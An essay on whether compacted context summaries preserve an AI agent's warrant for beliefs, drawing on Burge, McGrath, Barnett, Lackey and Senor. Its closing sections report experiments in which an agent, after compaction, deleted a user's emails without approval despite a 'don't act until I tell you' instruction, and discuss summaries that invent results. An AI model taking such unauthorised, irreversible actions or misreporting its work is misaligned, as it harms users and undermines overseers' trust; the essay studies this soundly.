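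McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, points out that Burge's argument is narrower than his conclusion, since it shows at most that memory preserves warrant during a continuous piece of reasoning. It does not follow that a belief you formed at school keeps its warrant when you next think of it, because no reasoning connects the two occasions. Burge nevertheless extended the claim to all retained beliefs in 1997. According to McGrath, he did so because he thinks retaining a belief is enough to preserve its warrant, even when the person has forgotten her reasons for it. Otherwise, she would need new reasons as soon as she forgot the old ones.

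McGrath then attacks the extended claim. Suppose you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because your six-year-old son once told you so. You had good reason to doubt him, but you have since forgotten where you got the belief and learned nothing more that bears on it. If memory only preserves, you are not rational to hold the belief. McGrath thinks this commits preservationists to saying that giving it up would be rational. But from your present point of view, the Hannibal belief looks just like your belief that there were three Punic Wars, so it would be arbitrary to drop one and keep the other.

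McGrath considers three replies. The first is that you are merely blameless, not rational, in keeping the belief. He answers that keeping it is positively appropriate given everything you now have to go on. The second, which draws on Owens, is that you are rational but your belief is not. McGrath does not see how anything except a person could be rational. The third is that your belief is still based on your son's remark, which is a bad basis. McGrath doubts this because the forgotten remark no longer helps sustain the belief.

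Burge has a better reply than any of these, because McGrath treats Burge's view about warrant as a view about rationality. Graham explains that warrant, for Burge, is a good route to truth. Your belief about Hannibal never had such a route, but Owens holds that it can be sensible to keep a belief that lacks warrant. Longworth (2021) notes a similar response in *Preserving Reasons*, from philosophers in the debate over testimony who separate the standards for knowing from those for believing rationally. As with the answer to Brown's case, the drawback is that you may be unable to tell which of your beliefs have warrant.

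The Hannibal case also doesn't affect the argument about proofs, which depends only on the claim that memory preserves warrant. The case concerns a belief that was unwarranted when it was formed, so it challenges the separate claim that memory can't generate warrant.

### What the agent needs for entry (b)

Entry (b) in the invented summary reads "The retry function cannot loop for ever". This function tries to resend a payment that has failed. Suppose the agent had argued that each attempt adds one to a counter, that no other code resets the counter, and that the function stops when the counter reaches the limit in the settings file. That argument has been discarded, but the agent will use its conclusion as the mathematician uses her lemma, inferring that the fault must lie elsewhere and starting to examine the payment queue. McGrath's complaint about the scope of Burge's argument does not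 arise here, because the agent is still working on one continuous task.

If the agent could use a result only while the grounds for it were in view, it could never finish a task whose grounds exceeded its window. Let $s_i$ be the number of tokens it takes to establish the $i$-th result, and $W$ the size of the window. A conclusion that depends on $k$ results would then require

$$s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k \le W$$

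If ten results each took 30,000 tokens of reading and reasoning, all that work would not fit in a 200,000-token context window. Checking the results one at a time would not help, since the agent would lose the first check by the time it made the last. Some results take much less work to check. The agent can rerun the tests, for example, and get back a line or two of output. The difficulty is with results like (b), which take about as much work to check as they took to establish.

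An agent has an option that Burge thought useless for people. Its designers could put a general premise such as "your summaries are usually accurate" into the fixed prompt, which the system never compresses, so the agent would not need memory to retain it. The agent could then accept (b) as probably true and finish the task. But the support for (b) would now be the compressor's track record, as with an instrument reading, instead of the argument about the counter.

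Burge's argument therefore gives agent designers a reason to want summaries that preserve warrant, but no evidence that any summary does. Its fifth premise is plausible for mathematics because we are confident, before we do any philosophy, that long proofs establish their theorems. The corresponding premise for agents, that they reach warranted conclusions across compactions, is the point in dispute. Seeing an agent carry on smoothly from entry (b) doesn't settle this, because it would carry on just as smoothly if the compressor had made the entry up.

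### What has to stay the same

For a step to keep its warrant in the way Burge describes, later reasoning must take up the same content with the same force, and the force must still belong to that content. For example, a mathematician proving by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational begins by supposing that it is rational. She also establishes along the way that if the square of a whole number is even, the number itself is even. If she remembered both sentences but confused the supposition with the established result, the proof would be ruined.

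"Memory and Persons" adds that the reasoner must remember the earlier step as her own. Otherwise, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she would have to acquire the warrant again instead of simply relying on the step. *Careers and quareers* (2009), a reply to Burge, disputes that preserving warrant requires one continuing person. It describes creatures that split in two at the age of twenty-one, with only one of the pair allowed to survive, and holds that warrant is preserved across the split. If that is right, an agent can rely on an earlier step after a compaction without first settling whether it is still the same individual.

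A compressor that paraphrases can change the content without writing anything that looks wrong. "The retry function always stops" is a harmless rewording of entry (b). But the argument about the counter established only that the function stops *if the settings file contains a limit*. If a blank setting means "no limit", entry (b) is stronger than what the agent showed. A useful test is whether the same conclusions follow from the new sentence as from the old one. Here, the new sentence also implies that the function is safe whatever the settings are.

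*Force* is easy to lose in a list of short entries because they are all written in the same flat style. The agent may have assumed for the sake of argument that no other code resets the counter, intending to check later. In the summary, "no other code resets the counter" looks like a finding. Dropping "possibly" from an entry changes its force in the same way.

A summary can preserve both content and force but lose the connection between them. Suppose the agent proved that the retry function stops and assumed that the queue function does. A compressor that wrote "queue function proved to stop; retry function assumed to" would keep both labels but attach each to the wrong function. The agent would then rely on a claim it had never established and waste time re-examining the one it had proved.

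Exact copying avoids all these changes, but a paraphrase can too, because Burge requires the same content, which different words can express. Even a perfect paraphrase leaves open the question that Sophie and Sam raised, since the compressor may have kept entry (b) only because it fitted with other entries, including the badly founded one about the customer table. A separate principle of Burge's entitles people to accept what others present as true, so an entry that fails to preserve its old warrant might still have another kind.

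## Is a summary that the agent reads back memory or fresh evidence?

Burge's argument helps an agent only if memory carries its earlier results forward. After a compaction, the agent may instead be like someone reading a note. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, explains the difference with a story about a detective who studies his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder. Later, without thinking about the clues, he tells the chief of police that it was Plum. Years afterwards, when he has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, he reads in his old diary that it was Plum.

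When the detective talks to the chief, he still believes it was Plum because of the clues, so his belief is as well justified as the clues make it. The chief has only the detective's word and needs his own grounds for trusting it. Barnett argues that the detective with the diary is in the chief's position, because a diary gives a person new reasons for a belief, while memory keeps the original ones.

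Entry (a) in the invented summary is "All 412 tests pass". If the agent remembers this result by reading the entry, its warrant for believing it is the test output it saw. If the agent is instead reading the entry as fresh evidence, as it would a diary, its warrant is that the summary contains that sentence, and whatever reason it has to trust its summaries.

### What it takes to retain a belief

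A causal chain from an old belief to a new one is not enough for retention. The chief's belief about Plum also goes back to the clues, through the detective's words. Longworth describes retention as one subject having the same belief throughout, as curtains can keep their colour. If scarlet curtains turn vanilla and someone dyes them scarlet again, they have not kept their colour, and the scarlet of one pair cannot move to another pair. He treats a message to oneself as testimony, because it passes on reasons only where there was a gap in the person's beliefs or reasons.

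An agent retains a belief only if an unbroken causal link connects the earlier belief to the later one, the content stays the same, and the agent makes no new judgement about whether to accept it.

Entry (a) fits the causal link requirement well. The compressor writes the summary while the history is still in the context, so the agent always has either the test output or the entry. If a belief is any content that the agent stores and uses as true, the agent believes throughout that the tests pass. The detective spent years with no belief about Plum. But Longworth also requires a single subject. In the standard design, the same model works on the task and writes the summary. If a separate model writes the summary, the entry is more like a colleague's handover note.

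The content of the summary is less secure. In the full history, the test output came just after a particular edit to the code, so it was clear which version had passed. An agent reading the summary has to work out which version "all 412 tests pass" refers to, and it may get this wrong. People seldom have to interpret their own beliefs in this way.

However, a summary isn't disqualified as memory just because the agent has to interpret its text. An ordinary language model has no record of its task outside its context, so even before the compaction it could use the test result only by processing text. Systems usually store the internal vectors the model computed from earlier text, but only to save work, since recomputing them from the same text would give practically the same answer. If processing text ruled out memory, the agent would never have remembered anything, even from one step to the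 next.

Whether the agent makes a new judgement depends on how it uses the entry. It might take the tests as passed and go on to examine the payment queue, as the mathematician uses her lemma. Or it might reason that its notes record a full pass and that its notes are usually right, which is a new judgement on new grounds. Designers can influence this, for instance by introducing the summary in the prompt as another model's notes, which encourages the agent to ask whether it should trust them.

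The compressor can also make a new judgement while writing. Entry (d), "Failures cluster after midnight", states a conclusion that the agent had never drawn, so there was no earlier belief to retain. Each entry therefore has to be assessed separately. Entry (a) plausibly counts as a retained belief if the same model wrote it, its meaning is still clear, and the agent uses it without first considering whether to trust it.

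A system could also carry over something other than text. Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, cites a survey that divides agent memory by form into token-level (text), parametric (the model's weights) and latent (internal numerical states). Latent compaction would turn the history into vectors and feed them straight to the model. The agent would then have no sentence to interpret or doubt, which is closer to ordinary remembering. But no one could check by reading the vectors whether the content had stayed the same, whereas an engineer can see when a text summary has dropped the word "possibly".

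### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a written record can be part of someone's mind. In Barnett's version of their example, Otto has chronic memory loss and relies heavily on a notebook. On Monday, a trusted source tells him that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and he writes down the address and who told him. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday, in Manhattan, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto already believes on Tuesday that the museum is on 53rd Street, because the notebook does for him what stored memory does for other people.

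Barnett doubts that the notebook works like stored memory, but he argues that anyone who counts it as part of Otto's mind should also accept that it preserves his original reasons. If Otto already has the belief on Tuesday, he presumably has it for some reason. The reason can't be that he found the address in his notebook, because he hasn't looked yet. It must be that his source told him, and it would be strange if his reason changed when he opened the notebook on Wednesday.

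According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carter and Kallestrup (2016) make a similar claim about knowledge. They hold that information in a notebook can be part of what its owner knows from memory, rather than something he learns again each time he looks. A compaction summary is in one way a better candidate than Otto's notebook, because the summary is in the agent's context at every step, while Otto has to take out his notebook and find the page. On this view, the agent still knows that the tests pass while it is working on the payment queue.

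Michaelian (2012) objects that the argument from Otto's case treats notebooks and biological memory as simply storing and returning information. Biological memory also regularly constructs new content, so he denies that the two are alike in the relevant way.

This objection is weaker against summaries because, like human memory, a compressor selects, rewords and combines. But this similarity does little to help a preservationist. Otto's notebook may be a poor model of human memory, but it preserves sentences very well. If a summary constructs content instead, there is less reason to expect it to contain just what the agent had warrant to believe.

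### The summary as present evidence

According to the rival answer, the agent's warrant for entry (a) is evidence it has now, namely that the summary contains the sentence. Barnett calls the corresponding view of human memory the *diary model*, and finds versions of it in Descartes, Roderick Chisholm, John Pollock and Richard Feldman. On this model, when you seem to remember something, you first learn a fact about your own mind. Whether you should believe what you seem to remember depends on your grounds for trusting apparent memories.

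Evidentialism leads naturally to this answer, because someone who has forgotten her original evidence needs other evidence for her belief to be justified. McGrath asks what that evidence could be. He is highly confident that there were three Punic Wars, but he can give hardly any evidence about the wars themselves for that number. He has better evidence about the weather, since he has just looked at the forecast, yet he should be less confident that it will rain later in the week. His evidence for the number of wars would therefore have to be about his own memory, such as the fact that he seems to remember it. But a young child can have justified beliefs from memory without having any beliefs about her memory.

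Many evidentialists reply that *seeming recollection*, the experience of seeming to remember something, supports a belief directly. The child needs no beliefs about the experience, just as she needs none about her eyesight. McGrath's main objection is that many remembered beliefs come with no such experience. You can have no feeling of remembering that Rome fought Carthage and still use that fact in an argument. Even when people have that feeling, they don't normally base the belief on it, but go on believing what they believed before.

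An agent avoids part of this difficulty because its summary is in its context whether or not it has experiences, and a capable model can reason about its own summaries. But it still needs a reason to think that a sentence in a summary is likely to be true. If it has no information about how accurately the compressor reports test results, its evidence for entry (a) is weak. Later compactions may also delete the record of any checks it makes.

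Barnett rejects the diary model for people who still have their original evidence. Suppose you formed one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday you have forgotten nothing, but you recall both conclusions without going over your reasons. The diary model counts the two beliefs as equally justified. Barnett thinks this is wrong because your reasons for them have not changed.

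After a compaction, however, the agent no longer has its original evidence, and Barnett gives a different verdict on a person who reads two entries in a forgotten diary. Suppose the summary also contains "All 60 browser tests pass", which the compressor made up. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent is justified in believing entry (a) but not the entry about the browser tests.
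2. For any claim a believer considers, there is at least one attitude she could justifiably take. If the agent can't justifiably believe the browser entry, it can justifiably suspend judgement about it.
3. The agent could then be justified in believing entry (a) while suspending judgement about the browser tests.
4. But nothing available to the agent favours one entry over the other, so it would be irrational to treat them differently.
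5. Therefore the two entries are equally justified.

A preservationist can again separate warrant from rationality and say that only entry (a) has warrant, even if the agent can't tell the two entries apart. Barnett answers that to call a belief justified is to recommend holding it, so justification can't require a believer to be arbitrary. They disagree partly about what we want the concept for. The preservationist's concept can help an engineer with the full log decide which entries to keep, but not help the agent decide which of the two to rely on next.

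On McGrath's own view, epistemic conservatism, the agent's earlier belief that the tests pass is enough for it to go on believing this without evidence, unless it has a special reason to stop.

The main objection to conservatism is that it makes rationality too easy to acquire. A gambler who has lost ten times in a row may conclude that he is due a win. He had no good reason to form this belief, but conservatism seems to make it rational as soon as he has formed it. McGrath replies that the gambler still has everything he needs to see that his reasoning is bad, and that this defeats his belief. The logician Gottlob Frege also held beliefs that contained the materials for refuting one of his axioms, as Bertrand Russell later did. But Frege was rational to accept the axiom, because finding the refutation took brilliance, while the gambler could find his mistake by ordinary thinking.

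David Christensen objects that conservatism favours a person's beliefs merely because they are hers. McGrath answers that the presumption in favour of a belief can rest on the fact that it is a belief, whoever holds it. If so, an agent should not rank its own summary above another agent's on the basis of authorship alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty involving a newly created mental duplicate of a person, and it is easy to reproduce with agents. If a new agent that has never worked on the task is given the same summary, conservatism gives it no warrant for entry (a) at first, because it had no earlier belief. Once the agent has held the belief for a moment, conservatism does give it warrant, even though nothing else about the agent may have changed.

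Both conservatism and preservationism make an agent's past directly relevant to its present justification. On *time-slice* theories, by contrast, only how things are at a given time directly determines what someone is justified in believing then. The past can matter only through what it has left behind, such as evidence that the person still has. The encyclopedia lists Moss (2015) as one discussion of the topic. These theories are simple and would let an engineer assess an agent's warrant without reconstructing how the agent reached its present state.

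Thomas Kelly raises the main difficulty for time-slice theories. In his example, two people work through a long argument and end up in exactly the same mental state, but one of them makes a serious mistake along the way. Only the person who reasoned correctly seems justified in the conclusion, and a time-slice theory can't allow that difference. The same problem arises with two agents that have identical summaries if only one of them saw the tests pass.

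| View | What warrants entry (a) now | What follows if the compressor made the entry up |
|---|---|---|
| Preservationism | The agent saw the test output. | The entry has no warrant. |
| Evidentialism | The sentence is in the summary, and the agent has reason to trust such sentences. | The entry has the same warrant as a genuine one. |
| Conservatism | The agent already believed it. | The entry has no warrant at first, but gains prima facie warrant once the agent believes it. |
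| Time-slice theories in general | Something about the agent's present state supports it. | The entry has the same warrant as a genuine one. |

### If the summary is a message from the agent's earlier self

Whether the summary counts as memory or testimony matters less to Burge and Dummett than to many other philosophers, because both think that testimony, like memory, can pass on warrant or knowledge. For Dummett, if the agent knew that the tests passed, a message from its earlier self can transmit that knowledge, much as memory would have kept it.

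Burge relies on his Acceptance Principle, which McGrath quotes. Under this principle, a person is entitled a priori to accept any claim that he understands and that is "presented as true", unless he has stronger reasons not to. If a stranger tells you that the museum is on 53rd Street, you may believe her without first having evidence that she is honest and well informed. Similarly, if entry (a) counts as testimony, the agent may accept it without knowing the compressor's track record.

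McGrath explains that Burge distinguishes the hearer's own warrant, which determines whether he is entitled to believe what he hears, from an *extended body of warrant*, which helps determine whether he knows it. The extended body also includes the warrant of the speaker and of anyone further back in the chain. The agent is thus entitled to accept entry (a), and because its earlier self saw the test output, it may also know that the tests passed.

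How we classify an entry matters much more when the compressor made it up. As a supposed memory, the entry has no warrant, because there was none to preserve, whereas if it is testimony, the agent is entitled to believe it but doesn't know it. McGrath reports that Edwards (2000) noticed this mismatch in Burge's view and preferred to remove it by denying that a hearer has any entitlement if the original source had no warrant. McGrath suggests the opposite, distinguishing a person's own warrant from the extended body for memory too. Matthen accepts a version of the Acceptance Principle for memory, but Burge told McGrath that he meant the principle only for testimony.

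The principle may not apply to summaries. Burge bases the entitlement on a conceptual connection between assertion, reason and truth. He denies that we are entitled to understand a clock's output as an assertion or any other expression of reason, so relying on a clock must have some other basis, such as experience of how well clocks keep time. A summary is harder to classify because it consists of intelligible sentences, but a language model produced them. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that such a model has no beliefs about what its words mean, a summary is probably closer to a clock reading, and the agent would need evidence that the compressor is reliable. The modest definition of belief does not settle this, since a system could store content and use it as true without its output being an expression of reason.

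Longworth raises another problem, this time for the claim that testimony can give the hearer the speaker's own reasons. It seems that you must already have a reason before you can form a belief because of it. But you could get the speaker's reasons only by accepting what she tells you. Suppose the agent treats entry (a) as a message. Its general grounds for trusting summaries support moderate confidence, while the test output that its earlier self saw supports high confidence. There are three possibilities:

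- If the agent adopts moderate confidence and keeps it, the test output makes no difference.
- If it adopts high confidence at once, it goes beyond the reasons that it has at that point.
- If it begins with moderate confidence and raises it after acquiring the old reason, it must be able to adjust its confidence to a reason that it has only just gained. Longworth finds it hard to believe that people who accept testimony can do this.

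Memory avoids the problem because someone who retains a belief does not have to form it again. Longworth asks whether the difference would disappear if memory were a rapid series of new beliefs, each derived from the one before. He thinks this is an implausible account of human memory, and that it would make it hard to see how memory preserves reasons, since the reasons would lapse with each old belief. But the same account is a fairly good description of a language model that computes each output from its context. The usual defence of human memory may therefore not apply to an agent, even between compactions.

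Longworth leaves open the possibility that testimony can preserve reasons. He questions the assumption that people must have their reasons before they form a belief, and suggests that some reasons become available to a person only when they come to know what those reasons support. If he is right, the agent could acquire its old reason by accepting its earlier self's message. He considers this suggestion plausible but does not fully defend it.

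### When the grounds are still in a store

Some systems keep the original evidence and link the agent's later statements to it. Joshi's Eywa, a memory system for agents that deal with the same users over many sessions, follows the rule "evidence before belief". It first stores what the user or agent wrote, and never alters it. It marks items such as dates, names, decisions and corrections, and a language model then derives short statements from the stored text. Eywa checks these statements against the source, requiring values such as dates and version numbers to match exactly, and links each accepted statement to its evidence.

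Suppose entry (a) had a link of this kind to the stored test output. On Barnett's account, the link alone would not restore the agent's original reason. The detective's clues may be on another page of his diary, but they do not justify his belief about Plum until he reads them. Only reasons he already has can justify it, and he does not have a reason merely because he could easily get it. The agent could use the link to regain its old grounds by opening the file and reading the output again.

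Someone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's view of Otto could reply that the stored output is already part of the agent's memory, just as the name of Otto's source is part of Otto's. The reply is less convincing for a file that the agent rarely opens than for a summary always in its context. The agent may also fail to find what it needs. Joshi lists "retrieval gaps", where the information is in the store but never reaches the model, among the common failures of memory systems.

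Even an unopened link can help the agent respond to a defeater. If the agent learns that one of its test runners is faulty, it can follow the link to find out which runner produced the result. This resolves much of the difficulty in Frise's case of Brown and her forgotten textbook, but only if the agent realises it should follow the link.

A link to a source also does not show that the source supports the entry. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do and why, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an agent's output from what supports it. They point out that a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Entry (a) might link to the test output it came from, but that output would contradict the entry if it showed 412 tests passing and nine failing. Even when a source supports an entry, Joshi notes, the source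 may be wrong. A user may have been mistaken or sarcastic, for example.

Joshi reports that answers based on Eywa were correct 90.19 per cent of the time on the non-adversarial questions in LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. This is the developer's own result, and it doesn't measure whether the stored statements had adequate support. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain of evidence and actions behind an agent's output. They also found that few systems report a way to detect changes to their records. If someone could alter the stored test output linked from entry (a) undetected, the agent could follow the link and still not know whether it was reading what it originally saw.

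## Does a belief gain warrant when the reason to doubt it is dropped?

Entry (c) in the invented summary is "The old customer table is unused". The agent read this in a code comment, and the compressor dropped a warning that the comments are out of date. After the compaction, the agent no longer has a reason to distrust the claim. If justification depends on the reasons a believer has at the time, the agent may now be better justified in believing the claim than it was before, even though it has only lost information.

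Lackey (2005) argues in *Memory as a generative epistemic source* that a person's belief can gain warrant when the person forgets the reason to doubt it. Preservationists hold that a belief can be justified from memory only if it was justified earlier, and she offers two counterexamples. In both, something defeats a belief when the person forms it, the defeater later disappears, and the person learns nothing new.

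### Arthur and Nora

As Senor retells the first case, Arthur's Aunt Lola tells him that the mayor of their city has been taking bribes. Lola is generally reliable, and she heard it from the mayor's secretary, who is also reliable, but she doesn't tell Arthur her source. The story is true, but the media are covering for the mayor, and every newspaper and station is reporting that the accusation is false. Arthur and Lola pay no attention to the news, so they never hear the denials. The cover-up is later exposed and widely reported, and they miss that too. Arthur still believes what Lola told him, and his only reason is still that she said so.

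Lackey holds that Arthur did not know about the bribes at first, because he had a normative defeater. He should have been paying some attention to events in his city, and if he had, he would have believed that the mayor was innocent. Once the cover-up is public, Arthur would know that the denials were false if he followed the news. Nothing he ought to believe now counts against what Lola said. Lackey concludes that Arthur now knows, from memory, that the mayor took bribes.

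Friends at college have convinced Nora that atheists are unreliable witnesses, so she accepts a defeater for what atheists tell her. Calvin, whom she knows to be an atheist, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. Calvin is extremely reliable, and Nora has every reason to think him competent and sincere. He catches her off guard, and she believes him without recalling her view of atheists. Several years later, she no longer holds that view, though she has come across no evidence against it. She still believes that Hitler was raised a Christian, only because Calvin told her.

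On Lackey's account, Nora's doxastic defeater at first prevented her from knowing, or even justifiably believing, what Calvin said. With the defeater gone, her belief still came from a reliable witness, and she has nothing that counts against it. Lackey concludes that Nora now has both justification and knowledge.

Nora's case is a better one against preservationism than Arthur's, because her position changes as a result of forgetting something. In Arthur's case only the news changes, and his memory does the same thing throughout. The exposure of the cover-up would have improved his position just as much if he had kept the belief consciously in mind the whole time.

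### Can a forgotten defeater still defeat?

Senor denies that either of them ends up with knowledge. Lackey had anticipated this response about Nora. Nora no longer has a doxastic defeater, because she no longer believes anything bad about atheists. A preservationist might say that the defeater has become normative, because she *ought* still to believe that atheists are unreliable and has merely forgotten it. Lackey replies that Nora had no good grounds for that belief to begin with, so it can hardly be something she ought to believe now.

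Senor responds by rejecting the assumption that only a defeater that exists now can defeat a belief now. He has long forgotten his own evidence that Lincoln was assassinated in Ford's Theater, yet preservationists think that evidence still justifies his belief. If so, a defeater that Nora has forgotten can still defeat hers. On this view, Nora still doesn't know, because she didn't know before she forgot the defeater and nothing has improved her position since.

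This comparison shows that a preservationist can consistently reject Lackey's verdict, but not that the verdict is wrong, since someone who thinks only present reasons count will reject both halves of the comparison. It also fits Nora better than Arthur, because Arthur has forgotten nothing.

Senor suggests, by analogy, that a change in the news doesn't repair the belief Arthur already has, even if Arthur could now form the same belief properly. In the analogy, Smith has exactly $25,000, the price of the car he wants, but he must also pay 10 per cent sales tax. The contract lets buyers pay the tax directly to the tax office within a week. Smith chooses this option with no intention of paying, takes the car and never pays the tax. Two months later the authorities repeal it. Smith could now buy the car with the same money and do nothing wrong, but he is still at fault for having bought it as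 he did, and for continuing to enjoy it with $2,500 unpaid.

The analogy is weak. Smith still owes the money because repealing a tax does not normally cancel old debts, and it isn't clear that a defeater leaves anything like a debt behind. The denials mattered because they were a reason to doubt Lola, and they stop being one once everyone knows that they were false. Lackey has the stronger argument about Arthur, provided that reports he never heard could defeat his belief at all.

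Philosophers are more evenly divided about cases like Nora's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Alvin Goldman, Huemer and Teroni among those who deny that forgetting a defeater can increase justification, and quotes Jackson's slogan for this view, "garbage in, garbage out". Reliabilism can support it. On Goldman's version, a reliable memory process yields justified beliefs if its input beliefs were justified, and Nora's was not. Feldman, Conee, Bernecker and McGrath agree with Lackey. On McGrath's view, it would be unreasonable for Nora to give up the belief, because she has no reason left to do so.

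Lackey can keep her verdict on Nora without approving of every belief whose faults the believer has forgotten. In an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Senor imagines coming to believe, for no reason, that President Kennedy loved green tea. By the next day he remembers the belief and has no reason to doubt it. Theories that count any stored belief as justified unless something defeats it imply that this one became justified overnight, which he finds unacceptable. Nora's belief is different because she got it from a good witness.

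### Where the justification comes from

In his strongest argument, Senor grants Lackey both of her verdicts. The argument depends on the difference between a belief's justification before defeaters are counted (prima facie) and after (ultima facie). He imagines a museum visitor who sees a piece of parchment in a glass case and believes it is red because it looks red. The visitor then reads a notice saying that a red light is shining on this exhibit. The notice belongs to yesterday's exhibit, and the light is ordinary white light, but the visitor doesn't know that. Eyesight gave the visitor prima facie justification, and the notice defeated it.

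Nobody concludes from such cases that perception is not a source of justification. Perception can supply only the prima facie kind, since it has no control over what else a person believes or ought to believe. Senor infers that a source of justification is whatever supplies prima facie justification, and that memory must meet the same standard. Let $P(t)$ mean that a belief has prima facie justification at time $t$, $D(t)$ that something defeats it, and $U(t)$ that it is justified ultima facie. Then

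$$U(t) = P(t) \wedge \neg D(t)$$

For both Arthur and Nora, $P$ is true from the start. $D$ then goes from true to false, which makes $U$ true. To show that memory is a source in the way perception is, Lackey would need a case where $P$ goes from false to true because the person kept the belief in memory. Removing a defeater can't provide such a case, because the person already had the justification that the defeater was blocking.

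The argument succeeds, but it weakens preservationism. The formula that Lackey attacked is about when someone *justifiably believes* something, which most naturally means ultima facie. If she is right about Nora, that formula is false, and so is Senor's claim that a belief's justification cannot rise while it is merely held in memory, unless his claim concerns only prima facie justification. The same restriction then applies to the series $w_0 \ge w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ for an entry that passes through many summaries. Repeating an entry still can't add support to it, but its overall justification could improve as the summaries drop the objections to it.

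Senor is therefore right that the support for Nora's belief comes from Calvin. But an agent deciding whether to act on an entry needs to know whether it is justified with all defeaters counted. Senor's argument does not refute Lackey's claim that forgetting can change whether a belief is justified in this sense.

Lackey replied to Senor in *Why memory really is a generative epistemic source* (2007). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a person who knows she is generally careful about what she believes has support for a remembered belief of uncertain origin, even if she has forgotten a defeater for it. She also argues that forgetting evidence and forgetting a defeater can affect justification differently, so our judgements about Lincoln's assassination need not determine our judgement about Nora.

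If the point about careful believers is right, it explains how forgetting evidence could differ from forgetting a defeater, and Senor's comparison between the two fails. Someone who forgets her evidence can remain justified because she still has her general carefulness to go on. If she forgets a defeater instead, she keeps that support and no longer has anything to weigh against it.

However, this reply changes what justifies Nora's belief. She now relies on evidence about herself, and preservationists have never denied that a remembered belief can become justified by new support from another source. The reply would also justify the belief about Kennedy, as long as the person is usually careful and has forgotten this one lapse. It reasonably defends the claim that Nora may now believe what Calvin said, but it does little to support the claim that her *memory* generated the justification.

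### Does dropping the warning improve entry (c)?

The warning about the code comments works the way Nora's belief about atheists did. It undercuts the comment as a source without giving any reason to think that the customer table is in use. The defeater was doxastic if the agent accepted the warning, and normative if the agent read the warning but ignored it.

On Senor's view, the warning still defeats the agent's belief after the compressor has dropped it, so the compaction cannot make the agent more justified in believing that the table is unused.

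On Lackey's view, the compaction may improve the belief, but entry (c) differs from her case. Nora had no good grounds for thinking atheists unreliable, so Lackey denies that she ought still to think so. A warning that code comments are out of date, however, may well be correct. If it also appears in the project's documentation, a careful agent would find it again, so it remains a normative defeater by Lackey's definition. The belief improves only if the warning was unfounded or the agent cannot find it again, for example because a user mentioned it once in a message that the compaction removed.

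Calvin was also a reliable witness, whereas the comment may be years old. If the table is in use, the agent could justifiably hold a false belief and delete data that the company needs. Before the compaction, the warning gave the agent a reason to check first.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dogramaci supports Lackey's side by arguing that we criticise beliefs to encourage people to be trustworthy informants. He argues that criticising someone who has forgotten why she formed her belief normally achieves nothing. This argument is weaker for agents, because an engineer with the full log can see that the compressor dropped a warning and change its instructions. A standard on which entry (c) is still unwarranted is therefore useful.

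### Does it matter that the agent did the dropping?

Nora's belief about atheists simply faded. In self-summary, the model that will rely on entry (c) had the warning in its context but wrote a summary without it.

In his earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Senor argues against the idea that a belief is justified whenever the believer is doing the best he can at the moment. His example is a debtor who owes you a hundred dollars and is able to pay, but spends the money frivolously instead. He can't pay you now, and if people are only obliged to do what they can, he seems to have done nothing wrong by not paying, but this excuse would not impress you.

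An agent that carelessly discards a warning is in much the same position as the debtor. For Senor, the carelessness doesn't affect the warrant for entry (c), because a forgotten defeater goes on defeating however the believer lost it. Carelessness does matter for Lackey, because a normative defeater is something that a person would believe if she had behaved responsibly. An agent that had summarised its work responsibly would presumably still have the warning, so on Lackey's account too the warning still defeats entry (c), and the entry has not gained warrant. The two views disagree about warnings that are lost through no fault of the agent.

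The agent might also have dropped the warning for a good reason, for instance because it had searched the code and found nothing that used the table. Its belief would then have improved because of the search. If a separate model wrote the summary, the agent is harder to blame for what is missing, although the system's designers may be at fault.

### How often do compressors drop restrictions?

The closest measurements are of users' constraints, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", which are only analogous to defeaters of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains that a belief is defeated when it loses, or fails to gain, some positive status such as being justified. A ban on deleting emails removes the agent's permission to act, but gives no reason to doubt that a particular email is spam.

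The analogy is useful because constraints and warnings about evidence both restrain the agent. A compressor that keeps mainly what the agent needs to continue could drop either without interrupting the work. But it could still drop warnings about evidence more or less often than constraints.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment prompted by a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. (A different team wrote *From Agent Traces to Trust*.) The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent could list, read and delete emails. When its context passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it. A scripted message, such as "continue", then prompted the agent to carry on but did not authorise any deletions.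 The team ran 100 sessions by combining 20 random seeds with five versions of this message, so the sessions were not fully independent trials.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions. The agent made unapproved deletions in 2 of those 25 (8 per cent), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the constraint out (37 per cent).

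Even when the user restated the constraint in the first message after the compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the compaction probably did more damage than losing the constraint. In one session from Wang and colleagues, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Nora's case is simpler because her belief about Hitler did not change when she lost the defeater.

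The team then built CONPACT, an evaluation suite to measure such losses more widely. They wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 50 long histories from each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. In the standard version, the constraint was in the user's first message and the history was about 100,000 tokens long. A language model judged whether the constraint was still present after compaction.

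On average, the compressors kept 17 per cent of the constraints. They did worst with constraints on how the agent should do its work. In the tool-use histories, adding "This is an important constraint" raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9 to 22 per cent with one compaction prompt and from 24 to 38 per cent with another.

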